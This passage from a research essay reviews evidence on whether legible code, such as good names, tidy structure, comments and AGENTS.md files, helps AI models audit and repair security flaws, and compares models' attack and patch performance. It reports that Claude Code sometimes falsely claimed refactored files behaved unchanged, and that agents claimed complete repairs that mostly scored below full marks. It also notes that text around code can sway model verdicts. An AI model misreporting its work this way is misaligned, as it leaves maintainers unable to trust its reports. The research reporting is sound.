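So far the checker has relied on programmers' existing habits, but programmers can also write code so that a tool can check it. Holzmann's *The Power of Ten* recommended this for software that controls spacecraft and other machines on which lives depend. Holzmann, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought that most coding guidelines had little effect. They tended to contain well over a hundred rules, and tools could rarely check whether anyone was following them.

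Holzmann's ten rules are strict, and each comes with a reason. Every loop must have a fixed limit that a tool can prove the program will never exceed. Functions may not call themselves, directly or through other functions. These two rules help a tool prove that the program won't run forever by accident. The program must claim all its memory at the start, which removes many opportunities to mishandle it later. No function should be longer than about 60 lines, so that it fits on one sheet of paper and a reader can check it as a unit.

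Another rule limits instructions that include or leave out pieces of code depending on the settings. With ten of these, the same source text can produce up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) different programs, and testers would have to test every one. The last rule requires code to pass at least one automatic checker every day without any warnings. Even if a warning is false, the programmer has to rewrite the code until it no longer appears. Holzmann's reason is that programmers often dismiss a warning and discover much later that it was right.

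This takes the idea of writing for a machine reader about as far as it can go. The evidence is thin, though. Holzmann reports "encouraging results" from experimental use at the laboratory but gives no measurements.

The rules also suit checkers that try to prove things about code. Holzmann bans function pointers, which let a program decide while running which function to call, because a tool may not be able to work out which one it will be. Engler's team found function pointers useful because Linux programmers had written many functions to fill the same slot, and the team could compare them. In one such group, 55 functions treated a certain input as untrusted, and the two that didn't were both bugs. Function pointers can therefore make proofs harder but comparison easier, and it isn't obvious whether an AI reviewer would benefit more from easier proofs or easier comparison.

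### Shrinking the part that needs review

Google went further and changed the libraries so that programmers could hardly make certain mistakes. It did this because, as *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains, many serious vulnerabilities come from *risky operations*, which are safe only if some condition holds when they run. The code that determines whether the condition holds may be in a distant part of the program, written by someone else. A large program may contain thousands of risky operations, and programmers have to get every one right.

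Google's restricted database library, for example, accepts only a special type of value, `TrustedSqlString`, because ordinary text carries no record of where it came from. Only a few approved functions can create this type, and they build it from trustworthy pieces of text. If a programmer passes in ordinary text, the program won't compile.

Experts still have to read the module that creates these values, because a mistake there would undermine everything else. An automatic check that the programming language already performs covers the rest. In an earlier talk, Kern described the aim as confining one class of flaw to a "very small, manually auditable fraction" of a program.

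The invoice company could do something similar:

```python
def download_invoice(invoice: PermittedInvoice):
    return invoice.file
```

Only the permission module would create a `PermittedInvoice`, after checking the user, so nobody could forget the check when adding a new page. Python would not enforce this by itself. Like similar languages, it relies mostly on naming conventions to keep other code away from a module's internals. Go and Rust are stricter. The design also doesn't prevent a wrong policy. If the permission module lets in anyone who has logged in, every page will have the same flaw, but a reviewer has one place to look for it.

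Kern's results are the strongest in this area. They concern cross-site scripting, in which a stranger's input runs as code in another visitor's browser, and attacks that insert commands into database queries. Kern's 2024 article *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* says that ten years earlier, Google tended to find tens of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024, the yearly number was in the low single digits across all the applications built on the new frameworks. The 2025 report puts the average at less than one reported vulnerability a year across hundreds of applications combined. It also says that for more than a decade, nobody had reported a database injection flaw in the applications using the safe interfaces.

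These are before-and-after figures from the company that built the system. There was no comparison group, other defences improved over the same period, and the figures exclude unreported flaws. But the fall from tens of flaws per application to about one across hundreds of applications is too large for any of these limitations to explain. Years of inspection had not produced such a fall. Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021), in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, note that reviewing and testing complex web applications had never given high confidence that such flaws were absent.

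Kern says the approach is for well-meaning programmers. Someone determined to bypass `TrustedSqlString` could rebuild untrusted text one character at a time from approved pieces. According to Kern, this hasn't been a significant problem at Google, because such code would look obviously wrong.

In Anderson's terms, interfaces like these lower K, while visible exceptions only lower λ. However, a flaw in the reviewed core affects every program that uses it.

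### Does familiarity help AI reviewers?

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 show no consistent link between how common a programming language is in public code and how well language models audit code written in it. Such a link would be plausible, for libraries as well as languages, because the models learned from enormous amounts of public code.

In *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, models had the highest F1 scores on Java, then C++, then C. F1 combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which used files containing several flaws at once, suggests instead that models struggle more with Python and C++ than with C and JavaScript. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) tested older models, including GPT-4o, and found no significant difference between the four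 most common languages in its data.

Other results don't fit the familiarity theory well. JavaScript is one of the most widely used languages, yet *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Multi-Language Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that the best model for it correctly identified examples of only 30.23% of the flaw types in the test. *A Preliminary Study of Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection* (2025) covered seven languages and found that all five smaller models did well on Go, which is much less common than Python or Java.

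These comparisons can't isolate the effect of familiarity. C programs have memory errors that Java mostly prevents, so a model that does better on Java may simply have had easier flaws to find. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 227 studies and found that researchers often used their own datasets and measures, which makes results hard to compare. C, C++, Java, Python, JavaScript and Go are also all widely used, so differences among them are little evidence of how a model would handle a language it had hardly ever seen.

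There is better evidence that familiarity with the *flaw* matters. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 models on 400 pairs of code samples. The models did significantly worse on rare kinds of vulnerability than on common ones. They were also weaker on flaws that depend on how an application works, including access control mistakes such as the invoice flaw. Rare flaws may be harder for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that lack of practice is the cause.

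The most relevant result on libraries comes from *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which compared five specialised AI detectors, two general-purpose AI agents and four traditional checkers on whole projects. Both the AI-based and the traditional tools performed worse because their information about what library functions do was incomplete. A tool might have no record, for example, that one function returns text from an untrusted source, or that another makes such text safe. Detection improved substantially when the researchers supplied precise descriptions of a project's own functions.

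That experiment tested auditing, which makes it more useful here than the many tests of how well models write code. But it varied the information the tools were given about a library, not the library's popularity. It supports the idea that a reviewer needs to know what the functions it meets do. A model may learn this about a popular library through training, and the result suggests that a good description can provide the same knowledge about a private one. A company with unusual code might then get much of the benefit by documenting that code, without switching to popular libraries.

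Giving the model more code to read is a less reliable substitute. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) added code from related functions to the function being checked. This lowered the GPT models' accuracy on C, significantly for GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, but sometimes helped on Python. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, however, attributes the poor results of earlier tests to missing context. Perhaps a short, accurate statement of what a function guarantees is easier to use than the function's full text, at least for small models. Stronger models that can run the program may have less trouble, because they can try an unfamiliar function and see what it does.

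AI-written code could make all this harder. Kaniewski and colleagues point out that models often ignore a project's existing libraries and write new code, so a program fills up with pieces that do the same job in different ways. They say this makes vulnerabilities harder to detect, though they offer the claim as background and did not measure it. The effect would be the same as at the invoice company, where a wrong number no longer stood out among four numbering schemes.

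## Experiments that change names, comments, structure and documentation

Researchers can test what legibility itself contributes by taking one program, changing only how easy it is to read, and checking whether a model still understands it. Most of these experiments change names, because a tool can do this automatically, normally without changing how the program behaves. Fewer experiments deal with structure or documentation, and most of those measure how well models edit code rather than how well they audit it.

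### Taking the names away

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four language models to summarise what a piece of code is for and to predict its output. A program's purpose often appears only in its names, so renaming should make the summaries worse. The predictions should stay the same, because names don't affect what a program does.

Replacing the names did make the summaries worse when the code had an everyday purpose. The team used ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, which are bundles of related data and functions. From the original code of one class, GPT-4o recognised the game Minesweeper and explained how a player wins. After the team replaced the names, the model described changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across the collection, GPT-4o's average score for describing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek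 V3's score fell the least, from 87.7 to 76.7.

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming contests, however, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly. Contest programmers put little information into their names to begin with. The median variable name had about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval. Contest solutions also tend to use standard algorithms, which a model can recognise from their structure.

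A company's invoicing software is probably more like ClassEval, so its names would matter more. The exact scores may be somewhat unreliable, though, because GPT-4o also did the grading.

The predictions also got worse, which is more surprising. In a preliminary test, the share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. The main experiment used only the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and tried several kinds of renaming. Its results were less consistent. On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with one kind of renaming but only to 89.8% with another. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 81.1% to 83.4% when neutral placeholders replaced the names. With only 37 programs, each accounts for 2.7 points, so small differences are weak evidence.

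Memorisation seems to explain part of the loss. Both collections are public, so the models may have been trained on the programs and their outputs. The team made up new inputs with different correct outputs and counted how often the models still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick did this nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones. The familiar names apparently triggered memorised answers. This slightly weakens the case for good names, because a model can't have memorised a company's private code, so bad names there wouldn't take away this advantage.

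### Names that point the wrong way

A missing name and a wrong name could do different kinds of damage. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested them separately. In one experiment, a model read a piece of code and had to choose between its description and that of a different program. The code had either its original names, neutral placeholders, or misleading names that fitted the wrong description.

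| | Original names | Neutral placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| **DeepSeek-Coder-V2** | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with real names. Misleading names lowered the same three models' scores by 20 to 25 percentage points and left GPT-3.5 Turbo close to guessing. The wrong answer was the one that fitted the names, so the names misled the models about the code's meaning rather than just confusing them.

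The same thing happened when models had to finish incomplete code. The existing lines of one function began to calculate how far a list of numbers typically lies from its average. GPT-3.5 Turbo finished the function correctly when the names were placeholders, but when the names suggested counting odd and even numbers, it added code that did that instead.

Names mattered much less when the rest of the code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type, such as number or text, a reader could work out from the surrounding lines, and changed only the name of each one. Accuracy differed from the original by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So models seem to rely on names most when the rest of the code leaves something unclear, as it does with the invoice flaw.

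Telling the models that names might be unreliable, or showing them examples, narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, all the models in this study are old, and they worked on short pieces of code without running them.

People may handle misleading names better than models do, at least with practice. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the outputs of the same 20 short functions. The best model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, got 63.8% right with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The students' overall score barely changed, from 40.5% to 38.7% and 38.0%. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6%) than with the originals (40.5%), though those figures are based on few answers.

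This experiment also tests whether models struggle with the same code as people, an assumption behind Nate B. Jones's advice to tidy code for AI reviewers. The assumption was partly right for the four models that reason at length before answering. The correlation between how hard the tasks were for each of these models and for the students ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the other three models, it was close to zero.

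In ordinary software, misleading names usually come from neglect. Suppose a programmer at the invoice company changes the rule behind `is_billing_staff` so that it also covers outside contractors, but keeps the name. Anyone who trusts the name will now misjudge who can see the invoices. On the evidence from Shen's team, a meaningless name would have been safer. A team that wants legible code therefore has to keep its names up to date, and a one-off clean-up could do harm if nobody maintains the names afterwards.

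### Do renamed flaws escape notice?

Predicting outputs and matching descriptions test a security reviewer only indirectly. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) tested models more directly while choosing one for a tool that explains security warnings. They used the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of more than 2,000 Java test cases covering 11 types of vulnerability. The models classified each case as vulnerable or not, first with the original code and then after the researchers had renamed the variables, methods and classes. The table gives each model's F1 score and its precision (the share of its reports that are correct).

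| | F1, original | F1, renamed | Precision, original | Precision, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| **o3-mini** | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| **Deepcoder 14B** | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

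The effect is much smaller than in the summaries. Three more models lost between 0.01 and 0.04. On average, the top three in the table lost less than 0.01 and the other seven lost 0.03.

GPT-4o's loss came almost entirely from false positives. It found nearly every flaw both before and after the renaming, but the share of its reports that were wrong rose from 41% to 47%. This fits the earlier suggestion that familiar code helps a reader dismiss false alarms. The pattern isn't general, because Deepcoder also found fewer of the real flaws after the renaming.

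Some of the weaker models' scores had little room to fall. If half the test cases are vulnerable, a model that flags every one gets an F1 of 0.67, and GPT-4o mini scored only 0.70 on the original code, so its steady score doesn't show that it can do without names.

The suite probably also understates how much names matter in real audits. Its flaws include database injection and cross-site scripting, which a reviewer can often spot from a call to a well-known library function. The team could rename a program's own variables, but renaming a function in Java's standard library would break the program, so a reviewer could still recognise the dangerous call. A missing permission check involves no such call, so a reviewer probably relies more on the program's own names to find it.

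Other research has found larger effects. In their review of the field, Kaniewski and colleagues cite six studies in which models detected vulnerabilities less well after researchers renamed, reordered or reformatted code without changing its behaviour. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored the reasoning that models gave for their verdicts. Changes that preserved behaviour lowered that score by 26.7% with a basic prompt and by 14.5% when the prompt guided the model with a standard catalogue of weaknesses.

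The second result matters because a model can give the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a maintainer needs the right reason to write a repair. The OWASP scores count only verdicts, so they could miss this kind of damage. The guided prompt's advantage suggests that information from outside the code can partly make up for code that is hard to read.

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), which covered four programming languages, found that obfuscation often made detection worse but sometimes improved it by removing cues that had misled the model. A reviewer may be more likely to notice that a function is unsafe, for example, if it isn't named `safe_download`.

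### Tidier structure

Code with excellent names can still be hard to follow, for example when a function has conditions inside loops inside other conditions. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, studied this using *CodeHealth*, a commercial score from the software company CodeScene that is meant to capture how easy a file is for people to understand. CodeScene's tool looks for patterns such as deep nesting, duplicated code and functions that do too many things, and turns their number and severity into a score from 1 to 10. A file that scores 9 or more counts as healthy.

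The team collected 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, half of them healthy, and removed all the comments. It asked models to *refactor* each file, which means reorganising the code to make it easier to maintain without changing its behaviour. The contest problems came with tests, and if a refactored file failed any of them, the model had broken it.

Five medium-sized models, with about 20 to 30 billion parameters each, refactored all 5,000 files. Because of the cost, the team tried only 1,000 files with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Claude Code, a coding agent that used the same model.

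| | Healthy files broken | Other files broken | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Coder 30B** | 19.3% | 27.9% | 31% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| **GLM-4 32B** | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| **Granite 4.0 Small** | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% |
| **Claude Code** | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% |

All five medium-sized models broke healthy code significantly less often. The two Claude systems had relative reductions of 17% and 27%, in the same range as the other models', but neither difference was statistically significant. The samples were too small to tell such differences from chance, so these results don't show that strong models no longer benefit from healthy code. Claude Code, for example, broke 19 healthy files and 26 others. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need about 2,600 files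 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap as big as Sonnet's, and this one had about 500. Borg and colleagues warn that they may have missed real effects here.

Claude Code's low break rate may reflect greater caution rather than a better understanding of the code, since it often just renamed variables and tidied the formatting. It both raised the CodeHealth score and passed the tests on only 19% of healthy files and 25% of the others, compared with 50% and 69% for Sonnet by itself. Claude Code sometimes claimed in its summaries that a file worked exactly as before when it didn't.

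There are other reasons for caution. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the metric. The experiment also compared different files rather than tidy and untidy versions of the same file. Harder contest problems may lead to more tangled solutions, and a model might break those solutions because the problems are hard. CodeHealth predicted breakages better than file length or the perplexity measure from earlier studies, but none of the three predicted them well. Simple models that combined all three scored 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

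The biggest limitation for security is that a model refactoring code only has to preserve what the code does, while an auditor has to judge whether the code should do it. A perfect refactoring of `download_invoice` would still let anyone with an account download everyone's invoices. Healthy files may also pass their tests more often after refactoring partly because they need fewer changes. When Qwen's refactoring passed the tests, the CodeHealth score stayed the same in 46% of healthy files, compared with 32% of the others. This advantage would disappear in an audit, because an auditor doesn't change the code.

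Refactoring is a better stand-in for repair, since a maintainer who fixes a vulnerability also has to avoid breaking the rest of the code. If the result also holds for repair, tidy structure would make AI-written patches safer, whether or not it helps anyone find the flaws. That would be useful because repair is often the slow step for defenders.

### Comments and readability ratings

The evidence on comments is thinner. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) asked nine models to rate the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. The models also rated three altered versions of each class: one without comments, one with confusing names, and one in which the researchers had fixed the problems that a standard code checker reported. Each model rated every version ten times.

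Removing the comments lowered 38 of the 108 average ratings, raised nine and left most unchanged. Confusing names had a much bigger effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings fell so far that only two of the 12 classes still counted as readable, although the code checker's results did not change. Fixing the issues the checker flagged made little difference, raising 16 ratings and lowering 14.

A readability rating is an opinion, though, and a model might give a low one to code it understands perfectly well. The sample was also unusual, because all 12 classes came from the public Java development kit, and the two with the most documentation belong to Java's standard library. The researchers kept the class names, so a model might not need comments to know what `java.time.Month` does. Comments on a company's private permission rules could matter much more.

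A rating also doesn't show what happens when a comment is wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, have seen AI reviewers spot mismatches between comments and code, as Asymmetric Research would expect. But the experiments with misleading names suggest that a model may instead accept the text and overlook the code. How often each happens probably depends on the model and on whether its instructions tell it to compare the two. Attackers can also write text in code to mislead a reviewer. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the text around a piece of code could change the security verdicts of all eight models tested.

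### Guidance files for AI agents

Some documentation is now written for AI agents. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Companies that develop agents recommend these files. If documentation makes code more legible to AI, these files are an obvious place to look for the benefit.

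Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found little sign that guidance files help coding agents complete tasks. They had four agents fix bugs or add features in 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written guidance files. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by the developers raised it by 2.4%. All of these changes could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones.

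Machine-written files also raised the cost of a task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents did act on the files, using a particular software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but overviews of the project didn't help them reach the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out machine-written files for now, and including only instructions that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

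*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study with newer models, compared three conditions: no guidance, the full file, and a set of topic pages that the agent could choose to consult. In that order, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With at most 17 tasks, the study would have detected even a 30-percentage-point increase in the success rate only 57% of the time, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

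Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative than the averages. In several near misses, the agent already had every fact that a guidance file might have supplied. One task required a program to renew its login token before it expired, but the agent made the program try again after a failure instead. Another agent worked out the right rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly.

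Guidance sometimes saved time. One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the whole file, it ran the set 2.4 times and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern only after looking through the results, and it covers just five tasks, so it needs confirmation. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues also found that guidance files made agents faster, which conflicts with the higher costs reported in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Guidance could well save money in a project where the file prevents wasted work and waste money where the file is a long general overview.

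These results are a good reason not to expect much from general guidance files, but they are weaker evidence about documentation for auditors. In both studies, the task description already specified what the finished code should do. An auditor usually starts without that information, so a sentence such as "only the owner or billing staff may download an invoice" could be the one fact that reveals the flaw. In the project-scale test of AI detectors, precise descriptions of what functions do helped substantially. A guide to the folder layout differs from these descriptions because an agent can discover the layout for itself.

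### Do stronger models need legible code less?

Several results suggest that the next generation of models may be able to read code however it is written, which would leave less reason to spend months tidying it for them. Neutral placeholders lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 11 points when it had to choose between descriptions, but barely affected three stronger models. On the OWASP suite, the renaming made little difference to the best models' results. In the refactoring experiment, the gap between healthy and other files was 9 to 15 percentage points for the medium-sized models, about 3 for Sonnet 4.5 and just over 1 for Claude Code.

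Other results don't fit. GPT-4o was one of the best models at summarising ClassEval with the original names, but its performance dropped more than any other model's when those names were removed. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* found that models trained to reason did better on ordinary code but were more sensitive to obfuscation. This may be partly because models that start with higher scores have more room to drop. Misleading names also remained a problem for models that handled meaningless ones well.

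The answer also depends on how we measure the benefit. Suppose a weak model misses 40% of the flaws in messy code and 30% in tidy code, while a strong one misses 4% and 3%. The gap is ten percentage points for the weak model and one for the strong model, but tidy code prevents a quarter of the misses in both cases. The refactoring results roughly follow this pattern. One percentage point may not be worth much effort in a small program, but it could be in a browser used by hundreds of millions of people.

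Accuracy also doesn't measure effort. In most of the renaming experiments, a model answered after reading a short piece of code, without being able to run anything. That is closer to the early AI reviewers that Mozilla found impractical than to the ones it uses now. A reviewer with tools can often make up for bad names by running the program and following the data, so illegible code would increase the computing time it needs. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen found that, across nine small models, correct answers took about 7% more reasoning text when the program's structure was harder to follow. If that were typical, legible code would save an attacker or defender only a little computing time. But these programs were short and self-contained, and working out an unfamiliar function probably takes much more effort when its meaning depends on hundreds of other files.

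Even a model that reads code very well also can't recover information that isn't there. It can work out exactly whom `f3` lets through, but if nobody at the invoice company recorded who *should* get through, and no other function shows it, the model has to guess or ask someone.

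## Experiments in which the same models attack and repair

The renaming and refactoring experiments can't show whether legible code speeds up attackers and defenders equally, as Anderson's cancellation requires, because no model in them had to attack code. Other experiments have had the same models both attack and repair code, and some have also varied how much the models knew about a flaw beforehand. None of these experiments changed how readable the code was, so they provide only indirect evidence about legibility. They are still the closest anyone has come to measuring whether information about code helps one side more than the other.

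### Flaws with no published answer

Most tests use flaws that are already public, so a model may have seen the answer during training. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this with five private test environments, each containing a program, the set-up needed to run it and a test suite. Four involve flaws the team had investigated, including some it had reported privately that were still unpatched. For the fifth, the team built a variant of a communication protocol. The labels, ENV-A to ENV-D1, hide which programs these are.

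The researchers tested seven systems, each combining a model with a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. A system had up to three hours either to produce a working exploit for a flaw or to repair it. Grading programs, written and reviewed by the researchers, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

A repair also had to keep the software working. A repair of `download_invoice`, for example, would have to block strangers while still letting owners and billing staff download invoices. One patch in the study stopped the security failures but scored zero because it broke something else.

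| | Attack | Repair | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ENV-A** | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| **ENV-B** | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| **ENV-C** | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| **ENV-D0** | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| **ENV-D1** | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In ENV-C and ENV-D0, no system earned any credit for a repair. Attack scores were 0.164 higher on average, but I wouldn't conclude much from an average over five programs that the team chose from its own areas of expertise. The two roles also have different standards, so a repair score of 0.5 isn't necessarily as good as an attack score of 0.5.

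The systems differed from each other just as much. Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 and 0.233. The four systems that did better at attack than at repair all scored above 0.5 on attack, and the three that did better at repair all scored below 0.14 on attack. The two groups' repair scores overlapped, so the systems that did better at repair than at attack did so mainly because they were poor at attack.

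Some of those low attack scores could reflect safeguards rather than a lack of skill. In an earlier test, *BountyBench*, OpenAI's Codex harness refused 14.1% of the time with one model and 11.2% with another. If refusals explain part of the gap, a system that looks safe in these tables may be just as capable of attacking once someone bypasses its safeguards.

### The same 209 flaws, attacked and repaired

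Heldt and colleagues also ran three systems on 209 memory errors that were already public. Each attack or repair either passed or failed, which makes the two roles easier to compare. An attack passed if it reproduced the visible signs of the flaw. A repair passed if the patched program compiled and those signs disappeared.

| | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Difference, in percentage points |
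|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| **Opus 4.7** | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

Many of the flaws came from the same projects, and the margins of error allow for this. GPT-5.5's deficit in repair is plausibly between 5 and 18 points, and Opus 4.7's between about 7 and 38. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead in repair could be chance, since its range of −1.8 to 15.1 points includes zero. The repair counts may be too high, because a patch could pass this test without preserving everything the software did before.

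With the same harness, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. This pattern would be worrying if it held for later models, but GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in 201 of 209 attacks, so a stronger model could improve little except at repair. Other attack tests also leave little room for higher scores. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes ExploitBench as a deliberately hard test built on 41 bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 100% on it.

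The kind of flaw also mattered. Twenty of the 209 involved a program using memory after releasing it. Opus 4.7 attacked all 20 successfully but repaired only 11. In two other environments, built around cryptographic weaknesses, repair outperformed attack by 0.596 and 0.204. Those environments differ in many ways besides the type of flaw, so nobody can yet give a general rule about which types favour defenders.

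The models received the same crash diagnostics whether they were attacking or repairing, so they never had to find the flaw themselves. This is a serious gap for studying legibility, because readable code should help most with finding flaws.

### How much depends on the harness

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does include finding flaws, and it covers more than memory errors. It uses 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Organisations had paid between $10 and $30,485 to the people who reported the flaws. One flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, closely resembles the invoice mistake. A user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked whether the user had permission. One agent repaired this by adding a condition that the project must belong to the user's own organisation.

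Each flaw comes with three tasks. In Detect, an agent must find a flaw in the system and prove that it is real. In Exploit, it receives details of one flaw and must exploit it. In Patch, it receives details and must repair the flaw without breaking the tests. Agents had up to three attempts at each task. Zhang and colleagues tested two of the models in both a commercial coding tool and their own simpler harness.

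| | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code** | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the team's harness** | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| **o3 in Codex** | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| **o3 in the team's harness** | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30 points higher on repair than on attack in Claude Code. In Zhang and colleagues' own harness, the same model, this time with extended reasoning, scored 7.5 points higher on attack. They suggest that the commercial products' tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Each of the 40 flaws counts for 2.5 points, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence, but this swing is large enough to take seriously.

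So a claim that a *model* favours attack or defence is incomplete without a description of the harness, and defenders can improve their position by building better repair tools even when attackers have the same model.

The original scores are mostly of historical interest. The best agent found only 12.5% of the flaws, and all these models have since been replaced. In June 2026, Daniel Vaughan still relied on *BountyBench* results for ten agents, in which Codex configurations ranked highest at patching.

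### What counts as a successful repair

The balance between attack and defence also depends on how strictly researchers define a repair. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) staged 23 contests of 15 minutes each. In each, two teams of agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4, defended identical machines while attacking each other's.

Defending agents patched at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents got into the opposing machine 28.3% of the time. But when success also required keeping the machine's services available throughout, the defenders' rate fell to 23.9%, and when it also required keeping every attacker out, it fell to 15.2%. Neither of these stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

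With only 46 team results, a non-significant difference doesn't show that the sides were equal. The sides also started from unequal positions, because defenders had full administrator access to their machine and attackers had only its network address. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops the agent software.

Heldt and colleagues tested repairs more harshly by letting attackers respond to them. GPT-5.6 Sol played both sides over a series of rounds. The attacker could read the defender's patch, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and changed the source code.

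That figure doesn't prove that publishing a repair is hopeless. An attacker also won the round, without needing a new exploit, if the repair didn't compile or broke the software. The team examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what had happened to the patch, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins came from attackers getting past a repair that had worked at first.

The rounds weren't independent trials either, because the agents' sessions and the state of the software carried over from one round to the next. A defender that misunderstood the flaw at the start could lose repeatedly for that reason. Of the 117 rounds, 49 took place in ENV-A. The experiment had no comparison group of attackers that couldn't read the repair, so it can't show how much reading the repair helped.

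In at least one round that the team reviewed, though, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, the attacker then read the patch, and a later test recorded a successful attack.

Better evidence of incomplete repairs comes from 524 intervals in the defenders' work when the original exploit had stopped working and the team tried others. At least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or about 18%. Some of these intervals included half-finished repairs, so 18% isn't the failure rate of final patches. But blocking the reported exploit doesn't always block the others, so a maintainer who tests only that exploit could easily be misled.

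The agents' own reports are even less reliable. In the private environments, agents reported a complete repair in 12 attempts with known scores, and nine of those attempts received less than full marks. Heldt and colleagues describe this as overstatement and don't infer intent to deceive.

### Does extra information help both sides?

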